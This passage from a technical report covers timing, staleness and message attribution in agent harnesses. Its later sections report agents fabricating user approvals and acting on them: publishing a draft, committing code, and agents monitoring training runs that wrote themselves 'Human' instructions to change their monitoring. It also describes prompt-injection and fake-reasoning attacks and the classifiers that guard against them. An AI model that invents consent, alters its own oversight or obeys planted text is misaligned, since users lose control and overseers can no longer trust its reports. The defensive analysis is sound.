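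The perfect scores come from an easy setting for Concord, since the prototype notices only changes made through one editing tool and the benchmark made all its changes that way. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, in which 17 coding agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, worked on programming tasks that changed partway through. All 17 scored zero in the ten scenarios where the agent's evidence described an outdated state. The grading was strict, because even working code got no credit if the agent hadn't checked the current state again. For five of the agents, the researchers added a notice of the change and a view of the current state, then deleted the conversation from before the change. The deletion brought the largest gain in four of the five, which again favours removing old information over warning about it.

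Correcting an entry in place can misrepresent an approval that came after it. Suppose a test report shows a pass, the user answers "yes", and a second run then finds three failures. If the harness rewrites the original report to show the failures, the user will appear to have seen them and approved anyway. For anything a user may have relied on, it is safer to keep the old entry, mark it as out of date and add the new result at the end. This also preserves the savings that harnesses such as Codex get from leaving earlier input unchanged.

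### Fresh facts and old plans

Even when every observation in the context is current, the agent may be following a plan based on an earlier observation. Concord does not revise such plans. Chen, Wang and Brinton (2026) give an example in *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans*. An agent stores a plan to ship an order, based on version 3 of the customer's requirement. The customer then cancels, which creates version 4. A second agent retrieves the latest requirement and the latest plan, which is still based on version 3, and ships the order.

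The paper distinguishes observation currency from derivation currency. Observation currency means that the agent's copy of a fact matches the current version, while derivation currency means that the version used to make the plan matches the current version. In the example, the agent holds version 4, which is current, so refreshing its memory again would change nothing.

The remedy, PlanFence, requires application code to label each plan with the exact versions of the facts it is based on. Before an important action, PlanFence gets the current version of each fact from that fact's owner. The action goes ahead only if the version attached to the plan, the version the agent holds and the current version all match. Otherwise the agent can replan once, and PlanFence blocks the action if the new plan also fails the check.

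In 30 runs where a requirement changed after planning, agents with PlanFence completed every task correctly. Agents that only refreshed their facts acted on the old plan all 30 times, but this was almost guaranteed because they refreshed after choosing the action. An earlier set of 30 runs without any checks better shows how the error arises. In 15 of them, the agent had the revised requirement and still took the wrong action from the old plan.

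The attached versions matter more than the checking software. S-Bus, Khan's server for shared documents, missed all 30 outdated plans when one agent made the plan and another carried it out, because its log for the second agent did not contain what the first had read. It caught all 30 when it was given the versions behind the plan. On simulated mobile networks, PlanFence added about 0.14 to 0.24 seconds per action. PlanFence cannot detect a fact that the application failed to list, or one that changes between the check and the action's effect. Programmers call the second case a time-of-check to time-of-use error.

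Like a plan, an approval can become outdated, because it is based on what the user knew when giving it. If the user said "yes" after seeing version 1 of a test report and the agent then fetches version 2, the approval is still based on version 1. The harness can detect this by storing the report's version with the approval. The agent can replace an outdated plan itself, but only the user can renew an approval.

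### Choosing which times to record

Each of the four timestamps has its own use, so a harness should store them in separate, clearly named fields.

| Timestamp | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| When the job read the world | Working out how old the content is and whether it covers a later change | Often unknown if the tool used a stored copy |
| When the job finished | Measuring how long the job took and whether it met a deadline | Makes the result of a long job look too new |
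| When the harness received the result | Measuring delivery delays and sorting arrivals by a single clock | Does not show the order of events elsewhere |
| When the model first saw the result | Ruling out influence on anything the model wrote earlier | Shows nothing about the age of the content |

If the harness can show the model only one of these, the time of reading is usually best, shown with the current time so that the model can work out how old the information is. A version identifier is even better where one exists. In the example with the colleague's change, comparing version identifiers would show that the tested code differs from the code about to be deployed, even if every clock were wrong.

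## How results of background tools enter the transcript

A result's timestamp or version number can help the model only once the result is in its input. Harnesses deliver results in several ways, and each allows a different mistake about order. To compare them, suppose the agent in the deployment example starts the tests in the background, and the user has told it to deploy only if they pass.

### A late result on the original call

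In OpenAI's interface, a developer can mark a tool as asynchronous. The model writes a call to the tool and carries on with other work, so for a while the transcript contains a call without a result. The application runs the job and sends the output in a later request, with the original call ID.

If the agent starts two test runs and the second finishes first, the ID lets the model match each report to its run. The ID does not prevent the error in the deployment example, where a "yes" typed before the tests finished appears after the test report.

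The application also has to continue the conversation from the right response. Each request identifies the earlier response it follows. If the user and the model exchanged messages while the job was running, the application must continue from the latest response but still use the original call ID. If it continued from the response that contained the call, the model's input would lack every later message, including any instruction to stop.

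Before the result arrives, the model may write as if the outcome were already known. OpenAI's sample code includes an instruction to use the actual result and never invent one.

### A receipt followed by a notification

The standard protocol for tool calls requires a result immediately after each call, as Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concurrency without Model Changes*. A harness can satisfy this rule by returning a receipt, such as the task ID in Claude Code, and reporting the outcome later. The transcript then records the receipt as the result of the call and the real outcome as a separate entry, often linked to the job only by an identifier in its text.

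*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a tool that hands a task to another agent and immediately returns that agent's ID. When the other agent finishes, the harness may append its outcome to the result of an unrelated tool call. If the first agent opened a file and found "three tests failed" at the end of the result, it could wrongly connect the failures with that file or assume that they had just happened.

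In voice agents, a result can enter the model's input before the user hears about it. In Gemini Live, Google's interface for such agents, an application can choose to wait for a quick function before it handles anything else, but Google Cloud warns that doing this with a ten-second job freezes the connection. When a background job finishes, the application can choose how the model should handle the result:

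- SILENT adds the result to the model's context without a spoken response.
- WHEN_IDLE makes the model respond once no exchange with the user is in progress.
- INTERRUPT makes the model respond immediately. In Google Cloud's example, the user has just asked for the time in New York, and the model announces a flight booking and never answers the question.

SILENT can reproduce the error in the deployment example. The application adds the three failures to the context, and the user, who hasn't heard about them, says "go ahead". In the transcript, the user's words look like a reply to the failures. The same can happen under WHEN_IDLE if the user speaks before the model announces the result.

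While a job is pending, the model may call the same tool again. Google Cloud considers this unlikely and suggests ignoring a duplicate until the first call has returned. It also recommends having the model tell the user to wait, because users who hear silence tend to ask "are you there?", which can trigger duplicate calls. LiveKit's toolkit detects duplicates by comparing only the tool's name, not the arguments. By default, it shows the model the running call and asks for confirmation before starting another. Developers can instead have the new call replace the old one, but because the arguments are ignored, a request to test version 2 would then cancel the unfinished test of version 1.

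### Futures

Programmers have long used futures, which are placeholders for values that a program has not finished computing. AsyncFC, a system by Feng and colleagues, lets language models use them. Each tool call immediately returns the name of a future, which the model can use as an argument in another call. For example, the model can start a search, receive the future f1, and write a call that emails f1 to a colleague. The harness sends the email once the search has filled in the value.

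AsyncFC adds finished results to the transcript at turn boundaries, between one model output and the next. It puts them in user-role messages that pair each future with its value, so a harness that works this way needs another way to show who wrote each message. If the model can't continue without a value, it calls await_future.

By default, AsyncFC runs tools one at a time in the order the model called them, so it saves time only because the model keeps writing while they run. If developers declare what each tool reads and changes, AsyncFC runs non-conflicting tools in parallel. If a call fails, AsyncFC cancels every later call that depends on it and reports the failed and cancelled calls to the model.

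The greatest possible speedup is

R = (T_LLM + T_tool) / max(T_LLM, T_cp)

where T_LLM is the time the model spends writing, T_tool is the total running time of the tools, and T_cp is the running time of the longest chain of calls that depend on one another. If the model writes for 60 seconds and the tools run for 60 seconds in total, with a longest chain of 40 seconds, the work takes 120 seconds in sequence and at best 60 with AsyncFC, so R is 2.

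The measured speedups were smaller, and accuracy hardly changed:

| Task | Model | Accuracy with ordinary calls | Accuracy with AsyncFC | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software bugs | GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.0% | 79.3% | 1.40× |
| Web search | GPT-4o | 54.8% | 53.2% | 1.26× |
| Questions that require several facts | GPT-4o | 75.0% | 75.0% | 1.24× |
| Tool use over several turns | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 65.3% | 1.17× |

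None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. The bug-fixing test is the most realistic because it uses 300 ordinary tasks and real delays. For the web search and factual question tests, the researchers joined unrelated tasks in pairs so there was something to do in parallel. In the Gemini test, they added ten seconds to every tool call.

AsyncFC's scheduler tracks which calls use the same data, but it has no record of why the model made a call. If the agent starts the tests, receives a future and writes the deploy call without waiting for the value, the scheduler runs the tests first and then deploys. It deploys even if three tests fail, because the test tool itself worked and the call therefore doesn't count as failed. A developer could prevent this by making the deploy tool take the test report as an argument and refuse to run unless the report shows a pass.

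Feng and colleagues recommend the method for actions whose output the model does not need, such as booking tickets and sending emails. These actions are also hard to undo, so it is most important that the model reads the earlier results before making these calls.

### Interrupts during generation

*Asynchronous LLM Function Calling* (Gim, Lee and Zhong, 2024) presented AsyncLM, an early system for delivering results while the model is still writing. The model writes a call, optionally with a name for the job, and goes on generating text. When the job finishes, the harness inserts the name and the result after the last token the model has written, and the model continues. If the model has nothing left to do, it writes a marker that pauses generation until the next result arrives.

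Special tokens mark the start of each inserted result. The harness prevents the model from generating these tokens, so the model cannot produce a fake tool result in the same format.

Inserting a result into a half-written tool call could garble the call, so AsyncLM queues results until the model finishes writing it. For example, if tests fail while the model is writing a deploy call, the harness holds the test report until the call is complete. By then the call has been sent for execution, so the deployment can start even though the harness had already received the report.

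Models need some skill or training to handle interrupts. Gim and colleagues measured how often a model made the right calls in the right order. With instructions and examples in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 58% with ordinary calls and 60% with interrupts, but interrupts lowered the score of the smaller GPT-4o mini from 55% to 41% and that of Llama 3.2 3B from 17% to 5%. After fine-tuning, the Llama model scored 66% both with interrupts and with ordinary calls in the same notation.

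AsyncLM finished tasks 1.6 to 5.4 times as fast as an agent that made one call at a time. The 5.4 figure relies on estimated GPT-4o timings, because OpenAI's interface did not allow insertions during generation. The researchers also tried stopping GPT-4o and sending a new request for each interrupt. Each restart added about 310 milliseconds, which made the agent slower than one that made its calls in parallel and waited for all of them.

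### Waiting for a result

OpenAI recommends giving the model a wait tool for when its next step depends on a pending result. The model labels each asynchronous call with a handle, such as "tests_1". The application keeps a registry that links the handle to the call ID and the running job. To wait for a result, the model calls the wait tool with the handle. This call is synchronous, so the model stops until the application responds.

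The application waits only for the requested jobs. It returns each result on the job's original call ID, then returns a status, such as "completed", on the wait call's own ID. OpenAI specifies this order so that the model has the results when it resumes. If the application sent the status first in a separate request, the model would resume without the test results. It could then easily mistake "completed" for a pass, even if some tests had failed.

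Handles must stay unique for the whole conversation, even after a job has finished. Suppose the agent tests version 1 under the handle "tests", gets a pass, changes the code and starts a second run under the same handle. A wait for "tests" might then match the finished run and return immediately, and the agent would deploy version 2 based on version 1's results. The application must also register each job before processing any wait that depends on that job, because the model can start a job and wait for it in the same response.

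An agent without a wait tool can poll, asking for a job's status from time to time. Each poll requires a model call, and the answer "still running" can be out of date before the model reads it. A wait tool avoids these problems, but the model reads nothing else during the wait. Unless the tool returns early when a message arrives, a "stop" from the user has no effect on the model until the job is done. OpenAI leaves the wait tool's behaviour to the application, so developers can build in an early return.

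A harness that lets the model wait for a result and also sends notifications may deliver the same result twice. If the repeated report has no job ID, the model could mistake it for the result of a second test run. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot CLI, delivered duplicates until a release in April 2026. According to the release notes in *npm @github/copilot 1.0.28* (2026), the harness no longer sends a notification if the model is already waiting for that result.

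### Shared memory without a single sequence

In AsyncLLM, the shared-memory system that Yakushev and colleagues built, results don't have to wait for delivery. In one setup, a process reasons about a problem while another writes a summary for the user. Each process has a view, which lists the blocks of memory it can read and their order.

Two processes can have the same blocks in different orders. If one block held the test report and another held the user's approval, one process could read the report first while the other read the approval first. Neither order would be official, so a record of what influenced an action would also have to include the acting process's view of the order.

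On 34 tasks that involved finding faults such as memory leaks in a stream of computer logs, AsyncLLM with a Qwen model got 19 right after reading an average of 55% of the events. An ordinary agent that read everything before answering got 21 right, and one that could answer early got 16 right after reading 59%. The paper warns that one process may take a harmful action before a slower reasoning or monitoring process can intervene. In the deployment example, one process could deploy the new version while another was still working out what the failures meant.

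### How well models cope with delayed results

AsyncTool, the benchmark by Shi and colleagues, measures delays in turns. Until a result is due, the environment replies that the result is not available yet. The researchers combined 358 single tasks, such as file operations and ticket purchases, into 712 sets of two or three. They scored individual calls, single tasks and whole sets.

| Model | Right tool (F1 score) | Right arguments (F1 score) | Single tasks completed | Whole sets completed |
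|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.2 | 84.1 | 67.1% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.1 | 78.3 | 62.1% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5 | 92.2 | 80.1 | 60.7% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus | 86.1 | 75.3 | 56.2% | 28.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3 | 43.7 | 12.5% | 1.3% |

The scores in the last column are low mostly because a model must complete every task in a set. A model that completes 67% of single tasks would complete about 36% of these sets if its successes were independent, which is close to GPT-4.1's 38%. The effect of delay is clearer when the same models are tested with different delays. Qwen-Max, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 completed 34–36% of sets when results took zero or one turn, but 26–31% when results always took two.

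When weaker models went ahead without a result they needed, they sometimes invented the arguments for the next call. Some models also used a tool from the wrong task, and some, mainly small ones, forgot a task altogether. Showing the model one successful example helped a little, raising Llama 3.1 8B from 1.3% to 6.7% and Qwen2.5 72B from 31% to 35%.

In AsyncTool, time passes only when the model takes a turn. In *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), the clock also runs while the model is generating. Its 1,120 scenarios take place on a simulated phone with email, a calendar, shopping and other apps. Events can happen at set times or in response to the agent, for example when a contact answers its message. The harness queues notifications and adds them to the transcript just before each model call.

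Two groups of scenarios deal directly with asynchronous events. In the Adaptability group, the agent has to change its plan in response to an event, such as a friend proposing a different meeting time. Scenarios in the Time group have deadlines. In one, the agent asks colleagues who will order a cab, and has to order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) notes that such scenarios also test whether the agent knows when to wait, and that Gaia2 provides a special tool for waiting. According to *SCLATE* (2026), which reproduced the environment, the simulated clock speeds up only when the agent calls that tool.

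| Model | All scenarios | Adaptability | Time | Time, ignoring generation delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 42.1% | 40.4% | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 34.8% | 38.1% | 8.1% | 26.7% |

GPT-5 failed every Time scenario when its thinking time counted against the clock, but passed a third of them when it didn't. In that third, it could work out what to do, but not soon enough. GPT-5 still holds first place on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard*, but the newest entries there date from September 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models would do. Any model that thinks for a long time between checks of its notifications would have the same problem as GPT-5.

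### Receipts mistaken for results, and lost notifications

An agent can mistake a receipt, which confirms only that a job has started, for the job's result, because both occupy the same place in the transcript. For example, if a test tool returns "success" to mean that the tests have started, the agent may conclude that they passed and deploy. OpenAI warns against a similar mistake with tools that ask the user a question, saying that the application should not complete the call by confirming that it has displayed the question.

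Clear wording, such as "Tests started, no result yet", removes one cause of the error. Wording alone isn't enough, because the models in AsyncTool went ahead even after receiving a message from the environment that the result was not available. For important actions, the harness can reject a call while a job it depends on is still pending.

The opposite failure occurs when a job finishes but the model is never notified. In *v1.0.5 regression*, Copilot CLI user vbomfim (2026) reported that background agents in version 1.0.5 finished and appeared as complete in the task list, but the model received no notification in all three tests. The user had to tell it that the work was done. With the same model and the previous version of the harness, both tests worked. In *Error resuming chat after long background Shell finishes*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reported that after jobs of 10 to 20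 minutes ended successfully, the chat showed an error and did not resume until the user clicked "Resume" or sent a new message.

The model cannot detect a lost notification from the transcript, because the transcript looks the same as it would if the job were still running. An agent waiting for the result may do nothing. The danger is greater if the user's approval doesn't mention the tests, because the agent may then deploy without learning that they failed.

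A list of running jobs, kept by the harness separately from the notifications, can reveal failed deliveries. LiveKit, for example, automatically gives the model a tool that lists the calls still running. If a job is missing from such a list and the transcript contains no result for it, something went wrong with the delivery. The harness can check for this itself before any important action, which is more reliable than depending on the model to check.

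### Turn boundaries or immediate insertion

Holding results until a turn boundary keeps the input of each model call fixed, so the harness can record exactly which entries could have influenced an output. It also works with any model and cannot corrupt a half-written tool call. The drawback is that the model works with old information until it finishes its output, which can take minutes if it reasons at length.

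Inserting results immediately shortens that delay, but agents can get much of the speed gain without it. AsyncFC was 1.4 times as fast as the ordinary agent on the bug-fixing tasks while adding results only at turn boundaries. Nobody has compared AsyncFC and AsyncLM on the same tasks. The tools in AsyncLM's tests took 110 milliseconds on average, so waiting a few seconds for the end of a turn would have cancelled the benefit, but the same wait hardly matters after a ten-minute test run.

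Immediate delivery is more useful when the news makes the model's current work wrong or dangerous. Even then, the harness doesn't need a model that can handle interrupts, because it can stop the generation and start a new call with the news in the input. A restart took Gim and colleagues 310 milliseconds, which was too slow for their short tool calls but is an acceptable delay for avoiding a faulty deployment. Frequent restarts would waste a lot of unfinished work, so it makes sense to keep them for urgent news. Google Cloud similarly recommends INTERRUPT only for critical alerts.

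For most agents, a simpler arrangement is probably enough. The harness holds results until the model has finished writing, then checks the queue once more before it runs any tool the model has called. If the model has called a deploy tool and the queue contains a report of failed tests, the harness returns the call unexecuted with the report and lets the model decide again. This would close the gap in AsyncLM, where a report could arrive while the model was writing a call and still come too late to stop it. It requires one extra model call when a relevant result has arrived.

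## Recording who produced each message

The harness has to record who produced each entry, because an approval counts only if it came from the user. Without that record, the agent can act without permission even when results reach the model promptly and in the right place. A mistake about who produced an entry also distorts the order of events.

In the deployment example, the question "Deploy now?" had the vector (1,2,0), with entries for the user, the agent and the test job, and the programmer's "yes" had (2,2,0). If the model had written the "yes" itself, the event would belong to the agent and have the vector (1,3,0). The user's entry would still be 1 because the user had done nothing since the original request. If the harness attributed this "yes" to the user, it would record (2,2,0), and the deploy call would appear to follow a genuine approval. Bollig's guards could not detect the mistake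 because they rely on a correct list of each participant's events.

Such mistakes are easy to make because harnesses also put automatic messages in the user role. According to Anthropic's developer reference, these messages in Claude Code include notices about finished background tasks, prompts from scheduled tasks, and messages from other agents.

False approvals have three main causes:

- The harness mislabels an event, for example by recording an automatic message as something the user typed.
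- The model writes a reply in the user's voice and then obeys it.
- The model mistakes outside text, such as a web page or a test log, for the user's words.

Ordinary code can fix mislabelling, but invented replies and misread outside text are harder to prevent because they depend on how the model interprets its input.

### Approvals that Claude wrote itself

Several public reports of invented replies concern Claude Code. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Gareth Dwyer (2026) describes asking the agent in January to preview a draft article and list its five worst errors. Claude listed five real typos, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy," and published the draft. When Dwyer questioned this, Claude answered, "Ha, no that was your message!", then fixed the errors and deployed again. Dwyer routinely ran the agent with permission prompts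 turned off, so the harness did not ask for confirmation.

In Dwyer's other example, Claude had searched for cheap flights but missed some routes. It asked whether to run the search again, then made up Dwyer's reply, "That's enough, thanks!" In the same reply, it had Dwyer promise to check the missing routes by hand.

*Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* (April 2026), a thread on the discussion site LessWrong, describes similar behaviour in agents that were monitoring the training of other models. Between checks, Claude sometimes wrote itself a message that began with "Human". Some of these messages contained instructions to change how it monitored the training, and Claude followed them.

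In one commenter's excerpt, Claude had asked whether to commit some changes (save them to the project's history) and update a file of standing instructions. A notice then arrived that a background agent had finished an experiment. Immediately afterwards came "Yes, please commit", followed by an instruction to change a default setting. Claude had read one file when the user interrupted to object, "I didn't type that". Claude replied that it would disregard the message and had not changed anything.

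The notice may have helped cause the invention. After a question, the next message in the user role is usually the answer. Here it was a notice, so the question was still open when the model continued, and an answer was a likely next piece of text. *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) links to a transcript of a similar case from a user called nathell. Claude asked, "Shall I commit this progress?", several background commands finished, and Claude then gave itself the go-ahead. Two cases are not enough to establish the cause, and Dwyer mentions no such notices in the January examples, only a suspicion that Claude had begun to use more subagents (agents that work for another agent).

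It is also unclear how often this happens because, as Dwyer points out, people tend to notice only when the agent gives itself permission to do something bad. A commenter in the LessWrong thread worried that a model might invent the user's permission to skip a test in order to take a shortcut without appearing to disobey. The reported cases don't show such a motive. Claude's invented replies stopped work in one case and authorized more work in others.

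### Harness or model

Dwyer originally thought that the harness, Claude Code, had labelled the model's internal messages as the user's, which would explain why Claude was so sure that Dwyer had written them. After people reported similar behaviour in other products, including ChatGPT's website, Dwyer added an update acknowledging doubts about this explanation. Dwyer also noted that the problem seems to occur when a conversation approaches the maximum length the model can read.

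Claude's confidence that the user wrote the message is weak evidence that the harness mislabeled it. The model rereads the transcript on each call and has no separate memory of having written any of it. It may therefore attribute a sentence that sounds like the user to the user, even if the sentence is correctly labeled as the model's. The wording also counts against Dwyer's explanation, since "Please deploy" reads like a user's instruction and not like mislabeled reasoning from the model.

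The LessWrong excerpt is more informative. Claude Code's screen marked the invented "Yes, please commit" with the same symbol as Claude's other output, and the user's real objection with a different one, so the harness had apparently recorded the invented reply as the model's own text. The screen does not prove what the model received, but it suggests that the model made the error.

Commenters in the thread suggested that a model could make the mistake by losing track of the special markers between turns, which normally keep a chat model from writing the user's messages. Language models learn to predict all kinds of text, including the user's side of a conversation, so a model that loses track of the markers may write what the user would probably say next.

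Cursor's staff confirmed a case in which both the harness and the model were at fault. In *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* (2026), Cursor user RYSH233 described a session in May with Claude Opus 4.7. After the agent offered options A, B and C, a message appeared that read "I choose B" in Chinese, with a date, a time and the tags that normally surround a user's request. RYSH233 had not sent it, but the agent treated it as a real choice.

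The staff identified two bugs. Cursor's software sometimes added a message telling the model to continue an interrupted reply when the reply was already complete. The model also copied tags from its prompt into its output. Cursor had not escaped these tags (converted them so that software treats them as ordinary text), so a copied tag could look like part of a real user message. Together, the bugs produced a loop of expensive requests. The staff later wrote that the false requests to continue had become much less common, but that they were still tracking the fake user messages and had no date for a fix.

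The independent page *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) lists a similar report. The model invented tool output, and even a user instruction, after some tool calls in a parallel batch were cancelled or seemed to return nothing. As with the unanswered question, the model was missing text it would normally have received.

The cases suggest that the model usually writes the false words, but the harness can create the situation that prompts them or fail to separate them from real input. A harness developer cannot retrain the model but can stop those words from authorizing anything.

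### Repairs in Claude Code

Claude Code used to treat scheduled-task prompts and webhooks, which are messages that other online services send when something happens, as keyboard input. Anthropic corrected this in version 2.1.183, released on 19 June 2026. According to Anthropic's release notes, these messages now count as task notifications and "can no longer approve a pending action" in auto mode. The harness enforces this rule, so it applies regardless of how the model interprets the message.

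Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a second model that decides whether to allow an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the output of its tools. If the harness labels "Yes, please commit" as the agent's prose, the classifier never sees it. This protection depends on correct labels, because an automatic message labeled as keyboard input could reach the classifier as the user's words.

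Version 2.1.205, released on 8 July, addressed replies that the model invents. Notifications from background tasks now include a statement that no human input has occurred. According to Anthropic, this prevents the agent from acting on approvals fabricated in the transcript. The statement appears where the error occurred in the LessWrong excerpt, between the open question and the model's next output. It works only if the model takes it into account, and Anthropic has not published figures on how often it does. It also cannot help when no notification comes before the invented reply.

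The same release added a rule to auto mode that blocks tampering with saved transcript files. Without it, a program or agent that could edit these files might add an approval that looked like the user's.

With the corrected labels and the new statement, the model can still mistake a web page for the user. To address this, auto mode has a separate detector that scans tool output before the agent reads it. If the text looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the detector adds a warning.

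Anthropic's (2026) changelog for Claude Code lists two further changes that affect who answers a question. Since 3 July, the agent no longer continues by default when the user doesn't answer a question in time. Since 9 November, in cloud sessions of Cowork, another Anthropic product, a hook (a script that runs automatically at a set point) can no longer replace the user's answer after a tool has returned it. Before that change, an entry could come from a real answer yet contain words inserted by a script.

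### How models perceive the speaker

The model's input normally includes tags that mark the role of each message. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tests whether models use these tags to determine who is speaking. The paper studies prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that a model will read.

Ye and colleagues built role probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate a text's role from the model's internal values. They trained the probes on passages of web text, putting each passage in the tags of five roles in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool output. The words were identical in all five versions, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. In ordinary conversations, text in user tags usually also sounds like a user, so a probe trained on them could not have separated the effect of the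 tags from the effect of the style.

For a token t, with internal values hₜ, the probe gives a probability for each role. The researchers called the probability of the user role Userness:

Userness(t) = P(user | hₜ)

A high Userness means that the model's internal values resemble those that user tags produce. Toolness and CoTness are the equivalent measures for tool output and chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning.

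They first applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85%. Without any tags, it was 83%. With the whole conversation inside user tags, it was still 85%, and the reasoning's Userness was only 2%. The probes had learned only the effect of tags, yet they responded to the style of the text when the tags were missing or wrong.

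The researchers then took 200 real conversations and put the users' messages in tool tags, as if an agent had found them on a web page. If the tags had determined the role, Userness would have fallen to about zero. In the four models tested, it stayed between 76% and 88%, and Toolness never exceeded 20%.

To test whether this affected behaviour, Ye and colleagues had an agent summarize web pages that contained a hidden command to upload a secret file. The command was always the same, but they introduced it with 212 different templates, some of which included a statement that the following text came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the agent uploaded the file 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. Among the templates with such a statement, attacks also succeeded more often when Userness was higher, so the statement alone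 does not explain the result.

A second attack imitated the model's reasoning. For each of 313 harmful requests, another model wrote false reasoning in the target model's style, and the researchers added it to the request. This attack succeeded about 60% of the time across six models, including GPT-5, although the requests alone almost always failed. Even absurd arguments worked, such as one that allowed a request because the user was wearing a green shirt. When the researchers kept the arguments but removed the target model's style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. This is stronger evidence that style matters than the correlation with Userness, because the researchers changed only the style.

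Tags alone therefore do not determine how the model identifies the speaker. Its internal values also reflect the wording and any statement about who is speaking, and in these tests those cues often outweighed the tag. Text also registered less as a system message the further it was from the start of the input, even when the researchers inserted system tags. This could weaken permission rules that a harness adds late in a long conversation, as Codex does when the user changes them.

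The probes covered only four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and newer or larger models may separate roles better. The attacks also used outside text, so applying the results to replies that a model has invented requires a further inference. If the same mechanism operates in those replies, it would explain why Claude insisted that Dwyer had written "Please deploy".

In these results, plain statements about the speaker changed the models' perception, so the new statement in Claude Code's notifications that no human input has occurred may well help. But a web page can contain the opposite statement, and the model cannot reliably tell which of the two came from the harness.

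### Origin labels outside the text

A harness receives each entry through a particular channel. Keystrokes come from the input box, test reports from a running program, and the agent's prose from the model. The harness can therefore record each entry's source in an origin label when the entry arrives, without having to infer it from the wording.

Once the harness has turned all the entries into one text, the labels showing who produced each message are no longer reliable. The model can copy the tags, as it did in Cursor, or outside text can imitate the user's style. Each label therefore has to be stored where neither the model nor its tools can write. The code that checks permission should read the label there rather than ask the model whether the user agreed.

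The following table applies this to the LessWrong excerpt.

| Entry | Who it sounds like | Origin label | Could it grant permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude asks whether to commit | The agent | Model | No |
| A background agent has finished | The harness | Task notification | No |
| "Yes, please commit" | The user | Model | No |
| "I didn't type that" | The user | Human | Yes, but it is an objection |

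When the model tries to commit, the harness checks for a human-labeled entry after the question. It finds none, so it refuses the call or asks the user. The model may still treat the commit as approved, but this mistake no longer leads to an unauthorized commit.

Claude Code attaches a similar label to messages in the user role. Its values include human, task notification, peer (another agent) and channel. An application built on Claude Code can label a message as human or as a scheduled run, but should leave the other values to the harness and Anthropic's servers. Anthropic warns that if the application uses one of those other values, Claude reads the message as the user's by default. The application has to mark other text that the user did not write, such as a fetched page, as synthetic. For permissions, it would be safer to treat text as the user's only if the harness can confirm where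 it came from.

The label can also distinguish runs of the same background task. In Claude Code, each run has its own ID, and the run's notification includes that ID even if it arrives after the next run has started.

A permission dialog goes further, because the user's answer doesn't have to pass through the model's text. In Claude Code, an application can receive each permission request with a request ID and return the decision for that request, so a model that writes "yes" in the conversation doesn't answer it.

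A message correctly labeled as the user's may still contain text the user didn't write. For example, a user may paste a test log in which a program wrote "approved for deployment" at the end. Claude Code lets an application identify pasted passages, and the harness can then mark them for the model. The marks help the model tell pasted text from typed text, but they don't show whether the user meant to approve something, because a user may also paste an approval on purpose.

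Summaries can also obscure who produced a message. If a model replaces the old entries of a long conversation with a summary that says "The user approved the deployment", that sentence comes from the model, even if it is true. The harness should keep the original approval, with its label, outside the summary and check that instead.

Labeling a message as human doesn't show what the user agreed to. If a real "yes" arrives while the agent is working, it can be matched to the wrong question. Anthropic found that even when its classifier recognizes that an action is dangerous, it often misjudges whether the user's real consent covers that action.

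### Subagents and other sessions

An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task among subagents, each with its own transcript. By design, the orchestrator's instruction appears as the user's message in a subagent's transcript, so, as Anthropic puts it, "tasks look fully authorized".

Suppose the programmer writes, "Deploy if the tests pass", and the orchestrator tells a subagent, "Deploy version 2." The orchestrator has dropped the condition, and the subagent's transcript contains no message from the programmer that would reveal this. In June 2026, Anthropic allowed subagents to start their own subagents, up to five levels deep, so an instruction can be reworded several times before an agent acts on it.

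Auto mode's classifier checks a task when the orchestrator delegates it, while the classifier can still compare the task with the user's messages and refuse the delegation. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews all the subagent's actions, because a web page may have hijacked it. If the classifier finds a problem, it adds a warning to the result but still passes the result on. The orchestrator then has to decide how to respond, and any harm the subagent has already done remains.

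According to Anthropic's changelog, since 1 July subagents have followed an orchestrator's messages as normal directions but never treated them as the user's approval. Subagents must follow the orchestrator's directions to be useful, but the orchestrator should not be able to give them more permission than the user has granted.

Separate Claude Code sessions can also send each other messages. Until a change in June, these messages carried the user's authority. Anthropic's *Cross-session messaging* states that such a message now never counts as the user's consent and cannot answer a permission prompt. The receiving model is also told that the message came from another session. Some other protections depend on the model following instructions, such as the rule against changing its permission settings at another session's request.

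The harness may also need to know which session sent a message. The sender writes its own name and address, and any program running under the same user account can forge them. Where possible, instead of relying on these, Claude Code gets the sender's process ID from the operating system, which reads it from the connection. This ID is unavailable on Windows. If another program forwarded the message, the ID is that program's. Operating systems also reuse process IDs, so Anthropic advises developers not to treat one as proof of identity.

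Delegation is safer if the agent sends a reference to the user's original permission along with the task. The harness could then look up the programmer's exact words, including "if the tests pass", before the subagent deploys anything, no matter how many times other agents had reworded the instruction.

If no grant covers the action, the subagent can ask the user directly. Since 22 June, background subagents in Claude Code have shown their permission prompts in the main session, along with the subagent's name. The orchestrator no longer has to relay the question or the answer. But the user may know little about the subagent's work, so the prompt should also show the exact action and the test result it depends on.

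## User messages that arrive while the agent is working

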